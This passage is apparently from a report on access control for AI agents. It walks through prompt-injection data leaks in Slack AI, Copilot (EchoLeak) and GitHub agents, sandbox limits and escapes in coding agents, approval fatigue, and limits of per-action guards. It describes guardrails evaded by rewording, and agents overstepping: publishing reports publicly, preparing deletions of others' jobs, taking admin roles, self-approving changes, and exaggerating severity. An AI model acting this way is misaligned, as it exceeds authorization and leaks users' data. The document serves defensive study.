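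The data an agent reads can also influence what it does next. A user of Hardy's compiler could supply a file name, but the programmer had already decided what the compiler would do with it. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so a sentence in a document can change which tool it calls. The wording of a request doesn't always reveal whether it is legitimate. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, gives the example of an email asking Alice for a project's revenue, which might come from her manager or from a malicious outsider. The two emails could be identical except for the sender.

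Finally, an agent mixes material from sources with different permissions. On a file server, a salary list and a public notice have separate access control lists. Once a search tool copies both into the model's context (the text the model reads before producing an answer or a tool call), nothing shows that their permissions differ unless the surrounding software tracks where each came from.

An agent usually has all three of these properties. Ordinary software can have some of them. Unix users, for example, have always combined programs as they go.

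### Four documented cases

Willison (2025) describes a recurring pattern in which a system has access to private data, reads text from an attacker and has some way to send data out. Security firms have demonstrated it in several widely used products:

| Case | Features, and the promise each kept | Promise that the combination broke |
|---|---|---|
| Slack AI (2024) | Private channels open only for their members. Everyone in the workspace can search public channels. Slack AI searches what the person asking may read. | Only members learn what a private channel contains. |
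| EchoLeak (2025) | Outsiders can send email to employees. Copilot answers only employees, using material they may read. | Outsiders cannot read an employee's mail and files. |
| GitHub MCP (2025) | Anyone can post an issue on a public project. Private projects open only for authorized accounts. The agent writes where its user may write. | Only authorized accounts learn what a private project contains. |
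| GitLost (2026) | Anyone can post an issue on a public project. The agent reads projects that the organization opened to it, and can comment in public. | Outsiders cannot read the organization's private projects. |

Slack AI answers questions by searching a company's messages. In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* showed how someone with an account in the workspace could use Slack AI to steal a secret from a colleague's private channel. The attacker posted an instruction in a public channel, which the colleague did not need to join. When the colleague asked Slack AI about the secret, the search put the attacker's instruction and the private message containing the secret into the same context. Slack AI followed the instruction and replied with a link that would send the secret to the attacker if the colleague clicked it. The reply cited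 only the private message, which made the attack hard to trace.

Slack at first considered only one of the features, search. On 19 August it called the evidence insufficient and explained that all members can search public channels, adding, "This is intended behavior." It described search correctly, but PromptArmor's complaint was about answers that combined search results with private messages and could contain a link. The next day PromptArmor published its findings and Slack (2024) released a patch. Slack said the problem arose only in "very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data.

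Microsoft 365 Copilot searches its user's mail, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes EchoLeak, which let an outsider exploit this search by sending an employee an email. The employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material and follow the instructions in the email. Its answer then contained an image whose address included some of that material, and the employee's browser sent the address out when it tried to load the image.

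Two of the barriers that should have stopped this were faulty. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections missed the email, and its filter for outside links missed links written in certain ways. The last barrier failed because of a feature interaction. The browser would load images only from an approved list of sites, which included Microsoft Teams. Approving Teams was reasonable as long as it supplied only its own content, but a Teams service would also fetch content from other addresses on request.

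Ravia compares the attack to an unprivileged program that uses a privileged one to reach protected files, which is Hardy's confused deputy. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

Researchers have continued to find similar flaws in Copilot. In June, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) described one that needed a single click. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered another chain of flaws, since patched. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more attack methods, together named ReLeak.

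On GitHub, programmers keep their code in projects called repositories, and bug reports or requests are called issues. For Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers connected Claude Desktop to a test account through GitHub's MCP server and asked it to look at the open issues in a public repository. One issue contained planted instructions. The agent followed them, read the account's private repositories and published details, including the test user's salary and plans to move abroad, in a proposed code change that anyone could see.

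No tool in this demonstration was malicious or compromised. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server alone. Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring the calls.

*GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) reported a similar leak through GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which let an agent respond automatically to events in a repository. Levi's team at Noma Security tested a workflow that started when an issue was assigned. It could read the organization's other repositories, including private ones, and reply with a public comment. The team posted an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. An automatic process assigned the issue, and the agent then published a file from a private repository. GitHub had guardrails against such leaks,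 but the team got past them by rewording the request.

The firms behind these four reports sell security products for AI, so they have a commercial interest in publicizing such flaws. Their demonstrations show that the leaks were possible, but not that criminals used them.

### When an assistant answers in front of others

An assistant can also leak data by answering an innocent question where people without access to the data can read the answer. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) gives the example of a chief financial officer who uses their own credentials to connect an assistant to a chat channel. A junior analyst asks about the pay budget. The assistant opens files that the officer may read and posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's salary to everyone in the channel. The system checked whether the officer could open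 the files, but not whether the channel's other members could.

Suppose Alice connects her assistant to a channel she shares with Bob and Carol, and the three of them may read these documents:

| Document | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project plan | yes | yes | yes |
| Supplier contract | yes | yes | no |
| Sales forecast | yes | no | yes |
| Salary list | yes | no | no |

If R(x) is the set of documents that person x may read, an answer in the channel may draw only on

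R(Alice) ∩ R(Bob) ∩ R(Carol) = {project plan}.

This protects every document, but it makes the assistant much less useful. Alice's assistant can use four documents when she is alone with it, two when either Bob or Carol joins her, and one when both do. If Bob asks about the supplier contract in the channel, the assistant has to refuse because Carol would see the answer, even though Bob is allowed to read the contract himself. Only Alice can ever learn from the assistant whether the sales forecast covers the cost of the contract, because that requires both documents. Adding a reader can only shrink the set of documents the assistant can use, and a guest from outside the company may reduce it to public information.

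Bhatt and colleagues recommend making this check before the model sees any document. For an email reply, the check covers every recipient, including anyone copied in. If any of them lacks access to a document, the assistant either asks Alice for permission to use it or leaves it out. Reviewing the finished draft is not enough, because a planted instruction can make the assistant disguise a confidential figure as something harmless, such as a suggested meeting date, and Alice would approve the email without noticing.

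Training a model on company documents involves the same trade-off. The model could reveal what it learned, so Bhatt and colleagues would let someone use it only if that person is allowed to read every document in its training data. Adding documents can therefore reduce the number of people allowed to use the model. A model for the whole company could learn only from documents that everyone is allowed to read.

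Filtering by audience can also make an assistant more useful. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) describes a method that labels each item in an assistant's memory with the people who were present when it was recorded. The model receives an item only if everyone now present belongs to that group, or if the item has been cleared for a group that includes all of them. In a test on 10,000 computer-generated conversation histories, no forbidden item reached the model, whereas a search that ignored the audience put forbidden items into 82 per cent of its contexts. Liu's method also found 30 percentage points more of the material that the audience was entitled to, because each search returned only five items and forbidden ones took up some of those places in the unfiltered search.

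These results depend on knowing who is present. Liu's system falls back to public information when it can't tell, so an office with unreliable membership records would get more answers limited to public information. Checking who can read a channel now also doesn't cover people who join later. If new members can see the channel's history, Dave can join next week and read an answer based on a document he isn't allowed to open.

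Kolhe, who works for the access-control company Okta, also recommends the intersection and presents EchoLeak as another example of the same problem. But the employee was the only person who could read Copilot's answer and had access to everything in it, so intersecting the rights of the people in the conversation would have changed nothing. To prevent EchoLeak, the rule would have to count any server that an answer can contact as a reader of that answer.

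### When agents pass work to each other

Companies also divide work between agents with different permissions. In the delegation chain described earlier, Alice's assistant gave a research tool only part of its own authority. But an agent with few rights can also hand a task to an agent with more, and the results then have to come back. joe-b-security, in *How ReBAC can Limit the Blast Radius of Agent Composition Flaws*, illustrates this with a scripted demonstration:

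1. Someone asks a shop for a refund of $2,400. A support agent handles the request, but it finds that refunds over $1,000 require a look at financial records, which it may not open.
2. The support agent passes the task to an operations agent that may open them.
3. The operations agent reads the customer's record and recommends the refund. It writes its findings, including the customer's personal details, to a shared results store.
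4. The support agent reads the findings and replies to whoever sent the request.

If the person who sent the request is an impostor who planted an instruction in it, the support agent's reply may contain the real customer's address and account balance. A smaller leak can happen without any attack, for instance if the agent mentions the customer's email address to confirm where the refund will go.

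The results store works like the notice file in the office example. The support agent cannot open the customer database, but it can open the store, where the operations agent has copied part of that database. A role check allows this because reading results is part of the support agent's job. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) therefore bases its check on who receives each piece of data, so one agent's permission to hold a value does not extend to every agent the value can reach. Blocking the support agent from the store would prevent the leak, but the agent still needs to know whether to tell the customer yes or no.

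Default settings can allow such hand-offs without anyone planning them. The security firm AppOmni found that a seemingly harmless agent in Now Assist, an AI product from the business software company ServiceNow, could recruit more powerful agents to carry out a malicious task. One cause was a default setting that grouped agents into teams. AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello said that this "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under those settings (The Hacker News, 2025).

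According to the AI Agent Index, ServiceNow customers can set who may invoke an agent and, separately, what data the agent may use. As the index describes them, neither setting checks whether the person invoking the agent may see that data. The index classifies AppOmni's finding as research into a risk, not as an incident.

### Are these just excessive permissions and model errors?

Many leaks through AI assistants have a simpler explanation, which is that employees already had access to files they shouldn't have. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that, according to Microsoft, Copilot shows employees only what they may already view. But they may often view far more than anyone intended, through public links, sites shared with the whole company and groups that nobody has reviewed for years. If Copilot shows an employee a layoff plan because of such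 access, the file's permissions were wrong before Copilot arrived. Copilot makes the mistake matter more, because the effort of searching by hand used to keep most people from finding such files, but the fix is still to correct the permissions.

Other leaks come from a single faulty check. In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that a coding error had let Copilot summarize emails labelled confidential, despite a policy that should have prevented it. Rapid7 describes a Copilot feature in GitHub Enterprise Server that compared code from two repositories without checking whether the user could read both. Testing each feature on its own could have found these mistakes.

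A useful question for the remaining cases is whether the agent could have done its job with less access:

| Case | Would narrower access have prevented the leak? |
|---|---|
| GitLost | Yes, unless the workflow needed the private repositories |
| GitHub MCP | Yes for the task in the demonstration, which needed only one public repository |
| Slack AI | No, because the user was asking about a message in their own private channel |
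| EchoLeak | Not without stopping Copilot from searching the user's own mail and files |
| Assistant in a shared channel | Only if its access changes with the people present |
| Refund hand-off | Partly, because the support agent needs the decision but not the customer's details |

GitLost fits the simpler explanation best, and Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* presents it as a configuration mistake. The GitHub MCP case fits too, although a programmer who wanted help with a public and a private repository together would still face the same danger. Slack AI and EchoLeak fit poorly because the products involved were meant to search private material.

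Model error explains another part of the problem. If models never followed instructions planted in the text they read, all four documented attacks would fail. Invariant Labs' attack worked on Claude 4 Opus, one of the strongest models at the time, and the GitLost researchers still succeeded a year later. But the salary answer and the smaller refund leak involve no planted instruction. In both cases, the model is answering a question someone asked. To withhold the right information, it would need information about who will read the answer and what each reader may see.

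## What does an agent's sandbox guarantee, and what lies outside it?

A developer can limit the damage a misled agent does without making the model resist every planted instruction. Coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer, often come with a sandbox for this purpose. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's argument that a sandbox's fixed limits on files, networks and programs are a sounder basis for safety than permission prompts or the model's own judgement alone. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both have such a sandbox, and both companies document what it covers.

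### File limits, network limits and approval rules

Suppose Alice asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a project folder on her laptop. Three sets of rules apply to the commands it runs:

| | Codex, by default | Claude Code with its sandbox on, by default | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File limits | Commands can change files only in the project folder and temporary folders | The same, but they can read almost any file on the computer | The operating system |
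| Network limits | Commands cannot use the network | Commands can contact a server only after the user or an automated reviewer approves it | The operating system, plus a filter in Claude Code |
| Approval rules | The agent asks before changing files elsewhere or using the network | Most sandboxed commands run without a prompt | The agent's own software |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* groups the first two under "sandbox mode", meaning what Codex can technically do, and separates them from the "approval policy", which determines when Codex must ask for approval.

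The agent's software applies approval rules before a command starts, based on little more than the command's text. If Alice approves "run the project's tests", her approval covers only the command's name, and the test program could do almost anything. The operating system restricts the test program while it runs, along with any program it starts. Anthropic therefore describes the sandbox as applying no matter what the model chose to run.

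The network filter in Claude Code is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that all permitted connections pass through. It compares the name of each requested server with a list. By default it doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can check where data is going but not what the data is. Codex has a similar filter, but it is off by default. If a user turns on network access and leaves the filter off, commands can connect to anything.

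Codex's sandbox is on by default, but users have to turn on Claude Code's, which doesn't run directly on Windows. If that sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has chosen a stricter setting.

### What runs outside

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, the typed commands that start programs. The agent's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow approval rules instead, and MCP servers on the same computer run with the user's full access. If Alice stops sandboxed commands from reading a folder, the built-in reading tool may still open it. The sandbox is therefore not a complete reference monitor, which would have to check every access. Anthropic advises anyone who wants a single boundary to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine, which isolates it from the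 rest of the computer.

Approval rules can also weaken the other limits. Some programs fail inside the sandbox, so Claude Code can retry a failed command outside it, and in manual mode it asks Alice first. But if she has written a rule that approves the command in advance, to stop repeated prompts, that rule also approves the retry, and the command can run outside the sandbox without her being asked. In the mode that skips permission prompts, commands may also contact servers that are not on the list. Both behaviours are documented, and users can switch off the retry and lock the list. They are still feature interactions, because a setting that controls when Claude Code asks for permission also changes what a command can reach.

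Claude Code's sandbox has had ordinary bugs too. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), its underlying software did not properly enforce network limits when the list of allowed servers was empty, even though an empty list should have been the strictest setting. Anthropic has patched the bug, and a test of that one setting could have caught it.

### Why file and network limits need each other

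Suppose the agent reads a planted instruction and follows it. What it can do then depends on which limits are in force:

| File limits | Network limits | What a misled agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Read Alice's private files, send them anywhere, and change or delete anything she can |
| Yes | No | Send any file it can read to any server, and download malicious programs |
| No | Yes | Change a file that an unrestricted program will run later, and use that program to reach the network |
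| Yes | Yes | Damage the project, send data to an approved server, and leave files that outside programs will act on |

If a sandbox limits only file access, a command that can read Alice's login keys, as Claude Code's commands can by default, could send them to an outside server. If it limits only network access, the agent cannot connect to a forbidden server, but it may be able to edit something that can, such as the file of commands that her computer runs whenever she opens a terminal. Each limit depends on an assumption that the other enforces. Anthropic's documentation warns users who loosen one limit to check that they have not undone the other.

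Even with both limits, the agent usually needs credentials for the services it is allowed to use. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, from the cloud company Vercel, points out that any program inside the sandbox can read and copy a credential stored there. Vercel instead keeps the credential outside the sandbox and adds it to requests as they leave. Claude Code can similarly give commands a placeholder that the proxy replaces with the real credential. Both methods prevent a program from copying the credential but not from using it, and they work only if the credential is sent to the intended service.

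In Docker Sandboxes, another product for confining coding agents, a developer's API key could sometimes go to the wrong server. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) explains that when a developer approved an add-on, Docker recorded the servers it could contact but did not check them again on later runs. A malicious update to the add-on could therefore redirect the key to another server without a new prompt. Docker fixed this in a version released on 30 November. As with the out-of-date lists that Google's Zanzibar guards against, the system applied an earlier decision after the add-on had changed.

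### When outside programs trust the agent's files

The last row of the table includes a problem that neither limit can solve. The sandbox controls what the agent's commands do, but Alice's code editor, version-control software and build tools usually run outside it with her full authority. These programs read the project folder and treat some of its files as settings to apply or programs to run. The agent is allowed to write to that folder, including its settings files, because its job requires changing the project. When a program outside the sandbox loads a settings file the agent has written, the text in it can become a command with Alice's authority.

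The outside program is then a confused deputy, and the file corresponds to the file name that a user gave to Hardy's compiler. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported flaws of this general kind in the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cursor and OpenAI issued fixes, while Google rated the two Antigravity findings as hard to exploit and did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

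Both Codex and Claude Code make some files in the project folder read-only, including their own settings and parts of the version-control data. Claude Code also protects the settings folders of some common editors. These lists help, but as with Hardy's billing file, someone has to extend them whenever a new program starts relying on a new file. Anthropic also warns that if a user exempts a script in the project folder from the sandbox, the agent can edit the script and then run it without the sandbox's limits.

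A complete ban on outside programs using the agent's files would make the agent's work useless to Alice, who wants to run the corrected program. She can run it in a sandbox too, or read the changes first, but at some point she or her company has to trust what the agent wrote.

Data sent over the network raises the same difficulty, because a filter can refuse a connection but can't control what an approved server does with the data it receives. In EchoLeak, an approved server passed the data on. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported in October that a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter could let an agent pass data out through an approved server. Smalley also reported that, according to the firm that found the flaw, Vercel needed time to work out a fix.

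### Reach and purpose

A sandbox limits which files and servers an agent's commands can touch. Alice also cares whether each action serves the task she set. If she asks for one bug fix and the agent rewrites half the project, the agent has exceeded its task without leaving the sandbox.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives three examples from inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and prepared deletions that would have ended other people's training jobs. In the third, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. An automated check on each action stopped all three. A sandbox might have stopped the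 first if the public site was not on its list of allowed sites, but the other two used the kind of access that the work required.

A list of allowed servers is a particularly imprecise way to limit an agent to its intended purpose. If Alice's team keeps its code on GitHub, the agent needs to reach GitHub, but the same server also holds public projects where anyone could read what the agent posts. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain this broad can let data leak.

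Most of the problems users report are also about purpose. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. When asked why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65 per cent said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51 per cent said it had changed more than they asked. Fewer, 34 per cent, said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

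Users can bring an agent's access closer to what each task needs by setting narrower limits for that task. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles for this, each combining file rules with network rules. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Even a sandbox that allowed only the access a task needs would let the agent make mistakes in the files it is supposed to edit, so someone has to judge the changes themselves to prevent that.

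### How closely do people check?

Approval prompts are supposed to let Alice make this judgement, since she knows what she asked for. But people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the 97 per cent figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

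Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may already have been faster clickers. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check.

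The survey by Wu and colleagues, which is independent of the vendors, supports the same conclusion. They asked about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or changing production settings, and 64 per cent of respondents said they often approved at least one type without close review. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61 per cent, not significantly lower than the 67 per cent among everyone else. People who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70 per cent) than people who did not (43 per cent). These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, and a quick approval can be reasonable when the action is familiar and low-risk. The survey doesn't show how often such approvals lead to harm.

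Requiring approval protects even less if the agent can give the approval itself. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study at a financial technology startup that had begun to require a review by someone other than a change's author. Of the 263 changes merged under this rule, 71 rested solely on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. A check of the account's rights would not have caught this, because the account was allowed to approve changes.

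Sandboxing can reduce the number of prompts, because commands that stay within the limits don't need one. Anthropic's *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of its post on sandboxing, reports that prompts fell by 84 per cent in the company's own use. That figure doesn't measure whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Many of those prompts are requests to go beyond the sandbox, often to reach the network. In the survey, using the internet, outside services or connected tools was the type of action that people most often approved without close review, at 36 per cent.

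## Can a guard that judges one action at a time enforce a rule about the whole?

An approval prompt covers one action, and many automated guards also judge each tool call separately. This is called per-action authorization, and it assumes that a run is acceptable if every step is. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) examine how that assumption fails for AI agents. They define a compositional authorization failure as a run, or a small set of runs, in which the guard's rules allow every action but the result breaks a policy about the whole task. If an office had a policy that Carol must not learn anyone's salary, it would be such a failure if Bob copied a salary into the notice file.

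A guard that remembers what the agent did earlier in the run can catch many of these failures. But even a perfect record of the run is not enough to catch violations of one kind of rule, which only show up when someone compares two runs.

### A policy in five parts

The policy that Pandey and colleagues use has five parts, and an agent has to satisfy all of them. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting next week:

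| Part | What it requires | How the assistant could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Actions stay within the user's task | It forwards Alice's mail to somebody |
| Purpose | What it discloses depends only on information that the purpose allows it to use | It picks a time to offer because of a private appointment |
| Provenance | Its output does not come from untrusted or off-limits sources in forbidden ways | It copies a stranger's text into the team's agenda |
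| Consent | Its disclosures stay within what the user agreed to share, one by one and in total | It reveals two days of her calendar, then two more, when she agreed to three |
| Delegation | It uses delegated authority only after checking that the authority is still valid | It opens Bob's calendar after Bob has withdrawn access |

A complete record of one run can show that the assistant broke the rules on intent, consent or delegation, and usually the rule on provenance. The purpose rule is harder to check because it concerns why the assistant disclosed something, which the record doesn't show.

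### A meeting time that depends on a secret

Alice lets the assistant tell her colleagues when she is free or busy, but not why she is busy. The assistant can read the reasons, because they are in her calendar. In the example from Pandey and colleagues, it behaves as follows in two possible versions of her week:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find a meeting time | Find a meeting time |
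| Free slots | Include 10 and 11 | The same |
| Reason for one busy slot | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |

In both runs the assistant reads the calendar, works out which slots are free and offers one of them. Each offer is true and contains only what Alice agreed to share. But if the assistant always chooses slots this way, a colleague who knows this can tell from an offer of slot 11 that Alice has an interview.

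This can happen even if nobody has attacked the assistant. If the interview ends just before slot 10, a considerate human assistant might also leave Alice some time afterwards.

The purpose rule needs two functions, both of which come from the policy. D takes the private information and returns the part that the agent may use, which here is whether each slot is free. The function α takes what the agent disclosed and keeps the parts that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered, any reason given and the recipient. If T is the set of runs the agent can produce, the rule is:

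∀t, t′ ∈ T: if request(t) = request(t′) and D(private(t)) = D(private(t′)), then α(disclosed(t)) = α(disclosed(t′))

If two runs have the same request and the same permitted information, they must disclose the same things. Runs A and B match on both but offer different slots, so they break the rule. The rule is a version of noninterference with one deliberate exception, which lets the free and busy times, but not the reasons, affect the offer. Like noninterference, it is a hyperproperty, a property of a set of runs.

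### Why one run is not enough

The main theorem says that if a guard sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm about the purpose rule, it never detects a violation of that rule. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any run t, and imagine an agent that can produce only t.
2. The rule can compare t only with itself. Its disclosures are the same as its own, so this agent obeys the rule.
3. A guard that flags t would therefore raise a false alarm about this agent.
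4. A guard that never raises false alarms must let t pass. Since t could be any run, the guard lets every run pass and detects nothing.

The proof doesn't depend on how the guard decides, so it applies to a list of rules, a careful person and any AI model, however capable. It also holds even if the guard records everything that happens during the run.

The theorem has no practical effect if other rules make the permitted information fully determine what the agent will disclose. Pandey and colleagues show that watching single runs is enough in that case. For instance, Alice could tell the assistant always to offer her earliest free slot. A guard could then check each offer against her free slots, and the offer could not depend on the interview. This rule is stricter than the original, and it stops the assistant from choosing a more convenient time.

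Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. If the assistant chose between slots 10 and 11 by tossing a coin, two runs could differ, and the formula would count this as a violation even though the choice revealed nothing about the interview. For such agents, Pandey and colleagues replace the formula with a requirement that, given the request and the permitted information, the probability of each offer not depend on the private reasons.

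One run cannot establish that either, because a safe assistant and a leaky one might both offer slot 11. Comparing runs provides evidence, but no finite number of runs gives certainty about every possible agent. Smaller leaks take more runs to find, and halving the difference in probabilities roughly quadruples the number needed.

### How much depends on forbidding false alarms?

Under the theorem's very strict definition, flagging a message is a false alarm if any agent that obeys the purpose rule could have sent it. Suppose the assistant writes to the team, "Alice has a confidential interview on Tuesday." Flagging this sentence counts as a false alarm, because an agent that sent it in every run, whatever her calendar contained, would tell its readers nothing and so would obey the rule. A real guard should flag the sentence, and the five-part policy lets it do so because the sentence goes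 beyond what Alice consented to share. The theorem therefore matters mainly for disclosures like "slot 11", which look ordinary by themselves.

Real guards also raise some false alarms. Anthropic reports that the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. The theorem doesn't apply to this check, which isn't guaranteed to avoid false alarms. But the check receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the results that tools return. Without the information that Alice had an interview, it would have little basis for treating one free slot differently from another.

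How well a guard can do once it may raise false alarms depends on how different leaky and harmless runs look. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measures performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaky runs that a guard blocks and the share of harmless runs that it allows. For any guard that sees one run, this is at most

½ + ½ × TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 if leaky and harmless runs look alike to 1 if they never do. Suppose a harmless assistant offers slot 11 in 10 per cent of runs and a leaky one does so in 50 per cent. TV is then 0.4, and the limit is 70 per cent. A guard reaches it by blocking every offer of slot 11, which stops half the leaky runs and a tenth of the harmless ones. If both assistants offer slot 11 equally often, the limit is 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

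A guard could also stop every violation by blocking all offers once the assistant has read the reasons. This would keep Alice's colleagues from learning about the interview, but it would also keep them from ever getting a meeting time.

### What a better-informed guard can catch

Pandey and colleagues divide violations of their policy into eight classes and ask what a guard has to observe to detect each one. Their answer is a ladder of levels, each of which adds something to the one before:

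| Level | What the guard can newly observe | What it can newly detect |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | The current action only | None of the eight |
| P1 | An estimate of what the user wants | Actions outside the task |
| P2 | Labels on data, and a label for the purpose | Uses of labelled data that don't fit the purpose |
| P3 | A record of where data came from | Outputs that draw on forbidden sources |
| P4 | What the user has agreed to share | A single disclosure beyond that agreement |
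| P5 | Delegated authority, and whether it is still valid | Use of authority without a fresh check |
| P5+ | Running totals for the whole run | Disclosures that are acceptable singly but excessive together |
| P6 | Transfers of data between domains | Labelled data reaching a forbidden output, with some false alarms |
| P7 | Other runs of the same task | Disclosures that depend on private reasons |

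Defining the classes and levels differently would change the order of the middle rows, but the last row would stay last because the theorem covers every guard that sees only one run.

The row for P5+ shows the difference between judging an action and judging a run. If Alice agreed to share three days of her calendar, a guard that checks each request separately may allow a fourth day. A guard that keeps a running total can refuse it. Both guards monitor a single run, but the second retains more information about it.

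Pandey and colleagues placed six existing guards on the ladder according to their published designs. In their assessment, human approval of each tool call covers none of the eight classes. Task Shield, which compares each action with the user's task, covers one, and RTBAS, which tracks where data came from, covers three. CaMeL, which restricts how data may flow and what each value may be used for, covers five. Fides and SAFEFLOW, which attach security labels to data, cover seven each. None of the six covers the last class, because none compares runs.

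The researchers scored the guards' designs without running them, so a bug could make a real guard perform worse than its score. The bottom score also seems harsh, although the researchers call their placements charitable. They assume a human approver sees only the current action, but Alice also knows what she asked for and could refuse an unrelated action. The experiments on approval fatigue suggest that she often wouldn't, but the cause would be inattention rather than a limit on what she can observe.

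The last column of the scores combines two very different failures. Pandey and colleagues mark a class as uncovered if a guard must either miss violations or block too many acceptable runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Fides, describes a simple version of the method in which whatever a model writes inherits the labels of everything it has read. If the assistant had read Alice's reasons under that method, the guard would treat any offer as confidential and refuse to send it to her colleagues, which would protect the secret but stop the assistant from doing its job.

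Costa and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and guarantee only that confidential data doesn't flow directly into a public output. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer a limited amount about that data. Preventing this would essentially require banning public outputs after the agent reads anything confidential, which they consider "too restrictive". They argue that controlling direct flows, together with ordinary rules on actions, is enough to stop most practical prompt injections. *PACE* (2026), a more recent guard that also checks tool calls, uses noninterference as a yardstick but does not claim to enforce it.

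An agent can also do harm through an action that its permissions allow, which is a different problem from the one in the theorem. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) simulated two agents that each had to resolve a security incident by a deadline. They competed for a single escalation slot, which went to the more severe incident. An agent could delay the other by altering the other's incident, which was outside its assignment, or by exaggerating the severity of its own.

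Two guards, one based on fixed rules and one on a model's judgement, blocked every attempt to alter the other agent's incident. In a version where both agents had time to finish, the guards reduced avoidable missed deadlines from 15 and 14 out of 40 to at most 1. But neither guard detected the exaggeration, because an agent is allowed to set the severity of its own incident. The simulation records each incident's true severity, so a guard with access to that record could detect the exaggeration in a single run. These guards failed because they lacked information, but in the calendar example even a complete record of the run would not help.

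### Can model judges see the difference?

Pandey and colleagues gave the steps of their scheduling example to nine AI models acting as guards. There were ten versions of the example, with different slots, reasons and wording, and each model judged each version three times. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7-max, Llama-4-Maverick, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3-30B. This is how often they raised an objection:

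| What the judge saw | Result out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The steps of the two runs, one at a time | 0 for eight models, 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| The steps of harmless runs that offer the same slot, one at a time | 0 for seven models, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| A step that openly forwards data to an outsider | 30 for all nine |
| Both runs together | 30 for eight models, 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

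The third row shows that the judges were willing to block things. Kimi-K2.6 made three objections in the first row, not many more than the one it made to harmless runs, so the three look like general caution.

The results in the first row are expected given the theorem, since a judge that sees only "offer slot 11" has no evidence of anything wrong. The last row is more informative because it shows that most of these models recognize the problem once they have the evidence. Llama-4-Maverick's score shows that the evidence doesn't guarantee a reliable judgement.

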